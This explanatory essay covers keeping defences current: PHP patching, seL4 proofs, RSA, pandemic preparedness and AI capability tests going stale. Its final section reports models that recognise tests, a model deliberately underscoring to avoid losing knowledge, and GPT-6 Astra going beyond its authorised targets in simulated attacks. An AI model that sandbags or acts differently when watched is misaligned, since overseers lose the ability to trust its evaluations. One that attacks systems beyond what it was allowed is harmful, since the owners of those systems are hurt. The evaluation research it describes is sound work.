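Secrecy also broke down at the end. On October 20 the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that the foundation brought the release forward by a day. The foundation could not release the patches immediately because the companies that distribute PHP were still packaging them. According to the foundation, one of those companies, Chainguard, then published its repaired version before the agreed time.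 This let attackers compare the old and new software to find the flaws while other users were still waiting for the patches.

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers stepped up their activity soon after the release. Later in October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had succeeded. Both accounts can be true if most attempts failed.

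### Getting patches installed

InfoQ reported that operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP at all, then looking for the right package and checking that it had installed. An organisation with an up-to-date list of its software could skip the first step, and maintaining such a list is a cheap form of upkeep.

Many servers ran versions of PHP that were far out of date. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Just before the emergency, only 85,000 (1.7%) ran the latest releases, and at least 758,000 ran versions so old that PHP's developers no longer fix them. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found a much higher share of old versions, about three quarters, but counted only services that disclose their version. Some of these servers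 may be safe, since companies that distribute PHP sometimes fix old versions themselves. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

If updating each of the 5.1 million addresses took someone 15 minutes, the total would be about 1.3 million hours, or 700 years of full-time work. The real figure is surely much lower, because hosting companies can update thousands of websites at once, but owners have to repeat the work for every patch. They had to do so only four weeks later, when PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. One of these existed because an earlier PHP2Shell repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

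Rewriting PHP's core in a memory-safe language could prevent most flaws of this type, but the extensions that made the 2024 repair difficult would make a rewrite even harder. Android's developers avoided this problem by making new Rust code work alongside old C++ code, and PHP's developers could try the same.

### What it takes to maintain a proof

Mathematical proof can rule out many more kinds of mistake than a memory-safe language can. seL4 is a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as its specification requires. The kernel took about two person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, including work on reusable tools.

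The proof covers only the code it was written for. It needs no further work if nobody changes the kernel, but when developers do, they have to repair every step that relied on the old version. Klein and colleagues described two such changes. A simple new function took a day to design and write, and less than a week of proof work. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but affected much of the kernel's logic, and re-proving the kernel took about a person-year. The amount of proof work therefore depends more on how many other parts a change affects than on how many lines it contains.

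At the 2009 rate, proving all 5 million lines of Android's Rust code correct would take more than 11,000 person-years. Engineers have mostly reserved such proofs for small, critical programs because they take so much work. But AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, so the work probably takes much less human labor now. A faulty proof from an AI system is less worrying than faulty code, because the checking program will reject it.

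AI cannot remove the need for assumptions, however. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let one program infer another's secrets from small differences in how long operations take. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so although every step in them was still valid, they covered less of what an attacker could do than people had thought. An owner who only reruns the proof checker will never notice this kind of obsolescence.

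A proof may also be correct but establish the wrong property. If the specification lets any employee read the payroll, software proven to meet it will too.

### Ageing cryptography

RSA, a widely used method for encrypting messages and signing documents, relies on the unproven assumption that very large numbers of a certain kind are hard to factor. Its public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can work out those primes can break the key. Keys of a given length have gradually become easier to break as computers and factoring methods have improved, and the usual remedy is a longer key. The US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop making new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys (about 309 digits) after 2013.

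Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk. The announcement does not show that longer keys are unsafe. Organisations that switched to longer keys when NIST advised it did so more than ten years before the announcement, but those that kept the old keys in forgotten equipment now have a more urgent problem. The speed of the work also suggests that the time between the first warning and a practical attack may shrink.

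Replacing a key protects only what its owner does with the new one. The owner can sign an old document again, but cannot recall an encrypted message that somebody copied in 2012. Anyone who breaks the old key can read that message, however strong the current keys are. A hospital that wants its records to stay secret for 50 years therefore has to choose encryption that will withstand the methods of 2076, whereas a shop that encrypts a one-time password needs the encryption to last only a few minutes.

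### Whether AI will use up the supply of flaws

Optimists about AI and security point out that a program contains a finite number of flaws. If AI can find nearly all of them, defenders can fix them and gain lasting protection. Pessimists reply that AI also helps people write much more code, which will contain new flaws. The disagreement is partly about how fast defenders fix flaws and how fast new code adds them, so a simple calculation helps.

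If developers add 40 flaws a year and each stays in the code for 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, the number of hidden flaws settles at 40 × 2.5 = 100. The table shows what happens if AI lets people find and fix flaws five times as fast.

| Situation | New flaws a year | Average life of a flaw | Hidden flaws in the long run | Patches a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 2.5 years | 100 | 40 |
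| Faster discovery and repair | 40 | 6 months | 20 | 40 |
| Same, with five times as much new code | 200 | 6 months | 100 | 200 |
| Same, with a fifth as many flaws per line | 40 | 6 months | 20 | 40 |

Finding flaws faster leaves fewer of them hidden, but in the long run it doesn't reduce the number of patches, because developers eventually have to fix every flaw they add. The yearly work falls only if they add fewer flaws, which is why Google emphasizes safer new code. At first, faster discovery increases the work. In the second row, developers would have to issue about 109 patches in the first year instead of 40, because they would be fixing old flaws as well as new ones.

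The number of hidden flaws also matters less than who finds them first. If attackers find one flaw in ten before defenders do, they get four a year in the first two rows of the table. Speeding up both sides equally would leave that number unchanged. Attackers are probably getting faster too, since AI models can now break into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks without help. Nobody was actively defending those networks, however. Developers have an advantage because they can search new code before anyone else sees it. A flaw they remove before release needs no patch, and attackers can't exploit it. AI would make defence more durable if developers used it mainly to remove flaws before release.

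PHP's experience in 2026 looks more like the demanding first year than the calmer period afterwards. Between July 1 and mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed another 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicated others or could not be reproduced, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). That is about one vulnerability and seven other reports a week, and the team had a backlog in October. AI tools have made such reports easy to write, and ruling out a false one can take as long as confirming a real one. The team uses an OpenAI system to check claims and group related reports, but a person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch.

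People's time therefore limits how far AI can shorten the life of a flaw. If AI found every flaw on the day it was written, but agreeing on a repair and testing it took 71 days, the average life could not fall below that. More capable AI may take over more of this work, although PHP's team had good reason to be careful with code that almost every request to a PHP website runs through.

AI shows little sign yet of exhausting the flaws in old software. The foundation scanned PHP earlier in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In August, other auditors then showed how dangerous the known flaw was, and the seven further critical flaws followed in November. PHP may have a large but finite supply of flaws that developers are now working through. But each better tool may find flaws that the previous one could not, in which case a clean scan shows only that today's tools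 can't find any more. The OpenBSD estimate has the same limitation, since the 67.6% covers flaws that people could find with the methods of 2005.

The pessimists' case is also unproven. AI-written code could contain more or fewer flaws per line than human code, and the AI systems that write it can also check it before release. Its effect will depend partly on the programming language, because AI can write a great deal of Rust while introducing few memory errors. If AI makes it cheap to translate old C programs into memory-safe languages, developers could remove a whole class of old flaws without finding each one.

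Even if developers fixed every flaw, computers that never receive the patches would remain vulnerable. They might even become easier to attack, because attackers can study each published patch, with help from AI, to find the weakness in the old version. If Cisco Talos is right that half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched, owners would gain more from automatic updates and from disconnecting unmaintained software than from finding the last few flaws in the newest version.

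## Protection against engineered pathogens

Protecting people against a new disease takes much longer than patching a website. PHP's developers took 71 days to repair a known flaw, but a website's owner could then install the patch in minutes. According to GAO, US planners want to be able to make enough vaccine for the whole population within 130 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The COVID-19 vaccines took far longer.

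AI systems that speed up biological research could also help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Most of the products in the US stockpile work against one disease, such as anthrax or smallpox, and an attacker could choose or design a pathogen that none of them treats. The stockpile would then be useless against that attack even if nothing in it had expired. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation is prioritising "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which work whatever the pathogen, because the range of possible threats is so wide. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has urged Congress to write such measures into the law on pandemic preparedness.

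Reusable respirators, indoor air cleaning, genetic monitoring of sewage and standby vaccine factories all fit this description to some degree, but they need very different amounts of upkeep.

### Reusable respirators

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes giving every essential worker an elastomeric respirator, a rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. According to the proposal, each one costs $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for a disposable N95, but a worker can clean it and wear it for thousands of shifts. The United States has about 50 million essential workers, so the 626 million N95s in the national stockpile in February 2022 would have lasted them less than 13 days at one a day. Elastomeric respirators also take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply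 of N95s.

The federation estimates that employers would spend about $3 per worker a year. That is the price of a $30 respirator spread over the facepiece's ten-year shelf life, so the estimate seems to leave out the cost of replacing the filters in year five.

How much money a reserve of elastomeric respirators saves depends on how many N95s it replaces. Relias Media's *OSHA proposes a formula for pandemic stockpiles* describes an early proposal by the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), under which employers would store, for each health worker, either 480 N95s or one elastomeric respirator with three filters. The table compares both options at today's prices and adds a smaller reserve of one N95 a day for 130 days, which is how long planners hope a vaccine will take. It assumes that an elastomeric respirator costs $30 with one set of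 filters, each further set costs $10, and a fit test costs $50 including the worker's time.

| Cost per worker over 20 years | Elastomeric respirator, three sets of filters | 130 N95s | 480 N95s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $50 | $130 | $480 |
| Replacements in years 5, 10 and 15 | $110 | $390 | $1,440 |
| All equipment | $160 | $520 | $1,920 |
| Equipment and a fit test every year | $1,160 | $1,520 | $2,920 |

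An elastomeric respirator is cheaper than N95s if it replaces more than 40 of them. The saving comes from needing one respirator instead of hundreds of masks. The two decay at similar rates, and replacements each year cost about 16% of the purchase price for the respirator and 20% for N95s.

Yearly fit tests would cost far more than the respirator. US employers who hand out elastomeric respirators normally have to run a full respiratory protection programme, which includes medical evaluations as well as fit tests. The federation says OSHA has relaxed these rules in past pandemics, and wants the agency to announce in advance when it would do so again. But leaving all fit testing until an emergency would be slow. If 10,000 testers each saw 25 workers a day, they would need 200 working days to test 50 million people.

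Filters generally fit only the same manufacturer's facepieces, so a facepiece that lasts ten years is of little use after five if its maker has stopped producing the filters. Moore and colleagues advise stockpile managers to record a separate expiry date for each component and to check regularly that the respirator model still has federal approval, which a manufacturer can give up voluntarily.

Some hospitals already use reusable elastomeric respirators. The University of Maryland Medical Center turned to them during the 2009 flu pandemic, according to Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*. But even among staff who used their respirators as expected, only 64% said they were always available when needed, according to *Storage and availability of elastomeric respirators in health care*. Among staff who moved around the hospital, those who did not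 use theirs as expected had about three times the odds of storing them away from the patients' area, compared with those who did. Inconvenient storage may have discouraged use, or people who disliked the respirator may have left it in a locker.

People who cannot wear a tight mask, such as those with a beard for religious reasons, can use a powered respirator that blows filtered air into a hood. A government expert quoted by Relias Media estimated that stockpiling these for a pandemic would cost 20 to 30 times as much as any other type of respirator, so they suit a minority of workers.

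### Cleaning indoor air

Air cleaning protects people without requiring them to wear anything. A portable cleaner draws air through a dense filter that traps nearly all particles. Far-ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in the air using light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates skin or eyes. The lamps produce a little ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

Engineers measure both methods in equivalent air changes per hour, the number of times an hour the room's air would have to be replaced to remove germs as quickly. If an infected person releases germs at a constant rate, the concentration in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the total air changes per hour. Adding four air changes per hour to a room that already has two therefore cuts the concentration by two thirds. This does much less for someone face to face with the infected person.

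Far-ultraviolet lamps have worked well in the laboratory. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps reduced the number in the air by 98%. There is also good evidence that older ultraviolet lamps, mounted near the ceiling so that they do not shine on people, can prevent infection. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5% of those that breathed air from days when the lamps were on.

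Results in ordinary buildings are weaker. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet appliances in Australian homes for older people and found 9% fewer respiratory infections per study period, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The appliances were in shared areas, so they could not prevent infections that residents caught in their bedrooms or from close contact with staff. These results make it hard to predict how many infections a country would prevent by fitting lamps in its offices and schools.

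The cost of upkeep depends on how many hours the equipment runs. In a classroom used for 2,000 hours a year, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 50-watt filter unit would use $15 of electricity and perhaps $60 of filters, or $75 a year. Manufacturers rate far-ultraviolet lamps to last from a few thousand hours to more than 10,000. A 15-watt lamp that lasts 10,000 hours and costs $500 to replace would need about $5 of electricity a year and a new lamp every five years, or about $105 a year. If left on day and night, the same lamp would last 14 months and cost about $460 a year.

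A school could save money by switching on its ultraviolet lamps only during an outbreak, but somebody would then have to test them while they sat idle. Even a lamp in daily use can fail unnoticed, because its output fades with age and people cannot see ultraviolet light. Checking it requires a meter. A clogged filter is easier to spot because less air comes out.

### Looking for pathogens in sewage

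Infected people shed genetic material from viruses and bacteria into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Laboratories can test the sewage for a particular virus, or read the genetic code in it to identify new variants. The most general method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

The US National Wastewater Surveillance System covers about 1,300 sites and 144 million people, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). It routinely tracks a short list of diseases, including COVID-19, flu, measles and mpox, so it is only partly pathogen-agnostic. But it can be fast. The COVID-19 variant BA.3.2 reached the United States in late 2025, and researchers had found it in the sewage of about 20 states by the time they had the first sample from a patient. They also traced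 its spread using a programme that tests international travellers.

The federal government built the wastewater surveillance system with more than $500 million of temporary COVID-19 relief between 2021 and 2024 but gave it no permanent budget, according to Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. In February 2026, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* reported that a new spending law seemed to have averted a crisis. But by June there was a proposal to cut annual funding from $125 million to $25 million, according to Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026). American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Requests Funding Support NWSS in FY2027* warned that CDC would have no money to sustain the national programme after September 30.

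The society asked Congress for at least $120 million a year, which is about $92,000 per site, or 83 cents for each person covered. At that cost per site, $25 million would pay for roughly 270 sites. Paying $120 million a year forever has a present value of $4 billion at a 3% discount rate.

Part of the network stopped reporting that September. CDC had hired a private company to test sites where state programmes were weak, under a contract due to end in August. In June, CDC said it would extend the contract to September 14 to allow time to award a new one. *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* (Ladyzhets, 2026) reported that CDC's website was warning of a "brief gap" in data from about 200 sites, or 15% of the network. COVID-19 was rising in the Northeast at the time.

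Most state programmes could continue for a while on earlier federal grants. Of the eight state health departments that answered The Sick Times, four had full funding until July 2027 and Ohio had funding until July 2029. These grants delay the effect of a cut and may also make it less noticeable to Congress. When the money runs out, the laboratories and some of the trained staff may remain, but the programmes stop providing warning at once. By contrast, a respirator bought in 2026 should still work in 2030 with no further spending, except perhaps on filters, which age.

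### The US vaccine centres of 2012

During the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States could not make enough vaccine before the virus had spread through the population. In June 2012 HHS (2012) announced three centres to prevent this from happening again, one each run by Emergent in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina and the Texas A&M University System. Together they were supposed to produce a quarter of the country's pandemic flu vaccine within four months. In ordinary times they would make small batches for other developers and train workers.

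HHS promised to support the centres' operating and maintenance costs after construction. Its contracts could last up to 25 years, and HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012) lists optional payments for readiness and "warm base maintenance" (keeping a plant staffed and able to start quickly). So the planners understood the need for upkeep. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014), officials expected enough money and customers, but outside experts were less sure.

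According to GAO's 2023 review, the government spent about $400 million setting up the centres, and their operators contributed another $205 million. Officials estimated that keeping one plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, or $90 million to $180 million for all three. That annual cost is 15% to 30% of the set-up cost, similar to the replacement rate for stored medicines. Before COVID-19, the government spent about $4 million a year on work at the three centres combined, at most about 4% of the cost of keeping them ready.

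In 2018 a federal team found that two of the three centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. The North Carolina centre, which had changed owners, left the programme that year without ever receiving an order under it. Officials at HHS's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which ran the programme, had sought money to sustain the centres, but HHS's budgets for 2018 to 2020 did not include it. BARDA officials also avoided formally declaring centres ready for their ordinary work, because doing so would have obliged the agency to pay fees it could not afford.

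Private customers could have kept the plants busy, but they feared that the government would push them out in an emergency. They were also reluctant because the plants had no record of making approved products, so a lack of past work made new work harder to get.

### What happened in Baltimore

In May 2020 HHS awarded Emergent a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve its factories for COVID-19 vaccines. The reservation cost $27 million a month, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by Democratic congressional staff. HHS had to pay even if the plant made nothing, although the fees counted towards the cost of any vaccine it did make. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors that reserving the space involved minimal costs. The contract required Emergent to keep the plant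 ready, but the plant was not ready.

Emergent's Baltimore plant had done mainly research and development for more than eight years. A federal adviser who visited in June 2020 found that most of its large equipment did not suit the new vaccines and that its staffing looked inadequate. The same month, the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine there in late July anyway, and later added Johnson & Johnson's in the same building.

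*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that Emergent acknowledged that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Microbes contaminated several batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in autumn 2020, and AstraZeneca's specialists concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson discovered that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated its own. Production stopped from April to July.

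The FDA eventually released more than 180 million doses made before the stoppage. But the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) put the number of wasted doses at 525 million, nearly three times as many. According to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, Emergent had disputed an earlier estimate of about 400 million, saying it showed a poor understanding of how such products are made.

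HHS ended the contract in November 2021. Congressional staff report that Emergent had received $330 million, while GAO says the government spent $506 million on the order. GAO counts another $272 million for reserving capacity at the Texas centre, so by its figures the government spent $779 million at the two sites in two years. Keeping all three centres ready from 2015 to 2019 would have cost between $450 million and $900 million.

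An unused vaccine plant is hard to keep ready because much of its readiness comes from production. Before a factory can supply the public, its staff have to make the product repeatedly and show that each batch meets the same standard. In doing so, they learn where contamination gets in and whether their records and cleaning rules work. Emergent gained little of this experience from the small batches it had made for clinical trials. BARDA officials also told GAO that they found it difficult to assess a plant's readiness when it was not producing anything.

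Neither the Texas centre nor Emergent's Baltimore plant could reliably make vaccine for the whole country. Underuse probably made trouble likely at both, and bad management made it much worse in Baltimore. An Emergent executive wrote in 2020 that he had warned senior colleagues about poor quality systems for a few years. Congressional investigators found that employees removed labels marking possibly faulty batches just before an FDA visit. The problems continued into the winter of 2021–22, when the staff had more than a year of experience. The Texas centre had been just as short of work, and it kept poor records and broke some procedures, but GAO reports no similar contamination there.

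### Factories that stay busy

Newer contracts mostly reserve capacity at companies that already make vaccines. In 2023 the European Union signed contracts for a network called EU FAB with producers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, including Pfizer, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). The producers must keep their plants up to date, train staff and monitor supplies, and in an emergency they would make up to 325 million doses a year. The European Commission's *EU FAB* (2022) put the overall budget, which doesn't cover the vaccines, at €160 million, or about 50 cents per dose of yearly capacity.

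Britain signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna in December 2022. The company's plant in Oxfordshire can make up to 100 million doses of respiratory vaccines a year in normal times and up to 250 million in a pandemic, according to Moderna's *Drug Substance Manufacturing Facility*. Its vaccines use mRNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make part of a virus. Adapting a vaccine to a new disease mainly means changing the genetic sequence, so staff can apply much of what they learned making the ordinary product.

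These arrangements deal with the main weakness of the 2012 centres, but no pandemic has tested them yet. In a pandemic, Moderna's plant would have to produce two and a half times its normal maximum, which would require extra workers and materials. If demand for ordinary respiratory vaccines fell, the plant could be underused. A factory that switches to an emergency vaccine also stops making something else that people need. Britain's agreement runs for only ten years, so keeping the capacity after 2032 will require a new decision.

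The United States has replaced its centres with BioMaP, a consortium of companies. When GAO reviewed the plan in 2023, BARDA had no dedicated funding for the consortium. GAO recommended a better way of managing the programme's risks and now considers that recommendation implemented. This is useful, but it does not fund production. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut $356 million from the agency that includes BARDA, according to The Nation's Health.

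### The case for stockpiling equipment

The defences differ most in how much protection would survive a year without funding.

| Defence | Approximate upkeep | What remains after a year without payment |
|---|---|---|
| Elastomeric respirators | $8 per worker a year, without fit tests | Nearly all the equipment |
| Air cleaning | $75 to $105 per classroom a year | Some protection, until filters clog and lamps fade |
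| Wastewater monitoring | $120 million a year for the US network | Laboratories and some staff, but no warning |
| Idle vaccine plant | $30 million to $60 million a year | The building, with fewer people able to run it |

This is a strong argument for equipment if governments tend to lose interest between emergencies. At the prices used earlier, respirators and spare filters for all 50 million essential workers would cost $2.5 billion to buy. Replacing them would cost $400 million a year, about half of the national stockpile's 2022 budget. Giving each worker 480 N95s instead would cost $24 billion at first and $4.8 billion a year for replacements. Workers could also use respirators from the first day, before anyone has identified the pathogen, and so keep food, water and electricity supplies running until a vaccine arrives.

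The federation puts the chance of a pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more, based on history. Spending $160 per worker on equipment over that period therefore works out to $1,500 to $4,000 per worker for each pandemic expected. The federation also estimates that an infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day, so the respirator would pay for itself if it prevented 4 to 12 days of absence per worker in each pandemic. Deliberate attacks would raise the probability, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

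The calculation assumes that people wear the respirators. OSHA expects a properly fitted half-mask to reduce the contaminants a worker inhales to a tenth. If she wears it for 80% of the time she is exposed, she still inhales 28% of what she would without it. A mask ten times as protective would lower this only to 21%, whereas wearing the original mask for 95% of the time would lower it to about 15%. Comfort, training and a convenient place to keep the respirator may therefore reduce exposure more than a better filter would. Air cleaning is useful partly because it protects people who have taken their masks off to eat.

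Respirators can also fail because they fit poorly. Even new N95s failed about half of the fit tests in NIOSH's study of stockpiled masks. Elastomeric respirators have adjustable straps and come in several sizes, but a worker who has never tried one on may pick the wrong size. A government could fit-test a sample of workers every year to find out which sizes to buy, then test everyone else when an outbreak starts, beginning with those at highest risk. This would be much cheaper than testing every worker every year, but some would have to work for weeks with a poor fit.

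Respirators and air cleaners also do little against diseases that spread through food, water, insects or touch, such as Zika, which mosquitoes spread, and Ebola, which people mostly catch from body fluids. An attacker who knew that a country had prepared for airborne diseases might choose one of these instead. But clean water, insect control, gloves and isolation already limit many of these diseases, whereas people cannot avoid sharing air at work.

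## Tests that measure dangerous AI abilities

Governments can time their preparations better if they know when AI models become able to help an attacker. Governments and AI companies find this out with capability tests, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each of its member companies has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set levels of ability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, and test results help a company decide whether a model has reached one of those levels.

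A capability test is a preparation against long-lasting risks, and it loses value almost entirely by becoming outdated, because its questions stay the same while the models change.

### How a test loses value

A test is saturated when every strong model passes it, so it can no longer show which model is stronger or how fast models are improving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science department, had this problem in spring 2026 with a suite of hacking exercises. Six of the exercises would each take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

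AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that these models were at the limit of what the suite could measure. Six tasks are also very few. A model that can solve 80% of such tasks has a 26% chance of solving all six, and AISI would need 14 tasks to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%.

Saturated tests can make a new model look less impressive than it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's simulated networks are harder. Mythos Preview completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete another. Ten attempts per model are too few to show conclusively that Mythos Preview is better, but the easier tests could hardly have revealed a difference.

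AISI keeps its test suite usable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its main measure of progress. The limit lets AISI compare models over several years, but the results understate what the models can do, and attackers don't have to follow the limit.

A test can also lose value if its questions or answers leak into a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. Epoch AI, a research group, tried to prevent this with FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians who wrote the hardest problems had to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, in case an AI system scanned their emails and learned from them.

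OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what leakage would produce. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few problems, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more, so it rules out massive leakage but not a small amount.

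Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models can probably do better. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, or hide an ability. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024), models read that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove knowledge from them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 34% instead of 99%.

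A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a smaller problem for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. A model can hide its skill at hacking, but it can't fake breaking into a network. Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret, and two from September 2026 conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results may conflict because the scenarios differed. GPT-6 Astra may also have recognised one test more easily than the other, or its training may have resembled OpenAI's test more closely.

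### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

The math benchmark FrontierMath does not measure dangerous abilities, but its unusually well-documented history shows how quickly a hard test can saturate. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4's 50 problems, each based on up to several weeks of research. When Epoch AI launched the tier on July 11, 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

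GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and by April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems then in the tier. It also solved the last problem no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

These scores are not all on the same scale, because Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If the original test marked correct answers to all 19 of these problems as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on its 50 problems. All models scored higher on the new version, although their ranking stayed similar. Without the corrections, AI could therefore have seemed to stop improving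 at mathematics once models had solved all the correctly marked problems.

### The institute's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into by itself. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

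AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

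AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. A model started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows computers.

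Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

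Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists reasons to interpret the results cautiously. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One important Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

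AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs therefore provide good evidence that the models could defeat the inner defences, but little evidence about the outer ones. This error gave the models an advantage, whereas the errors in FrontierMath made models look weaker.

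The two ranges also differ in how much warning they can give. The Last Ones awards credit for each step, so AISI could watch models get further for months before one finished. The main result on Zero Energy was pass or fail, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

### How long a test lasts

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
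| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| AISI's expert-level hacking tasks | No model could solve any before April 2025 | 73%, April 2026 | About 12 months |
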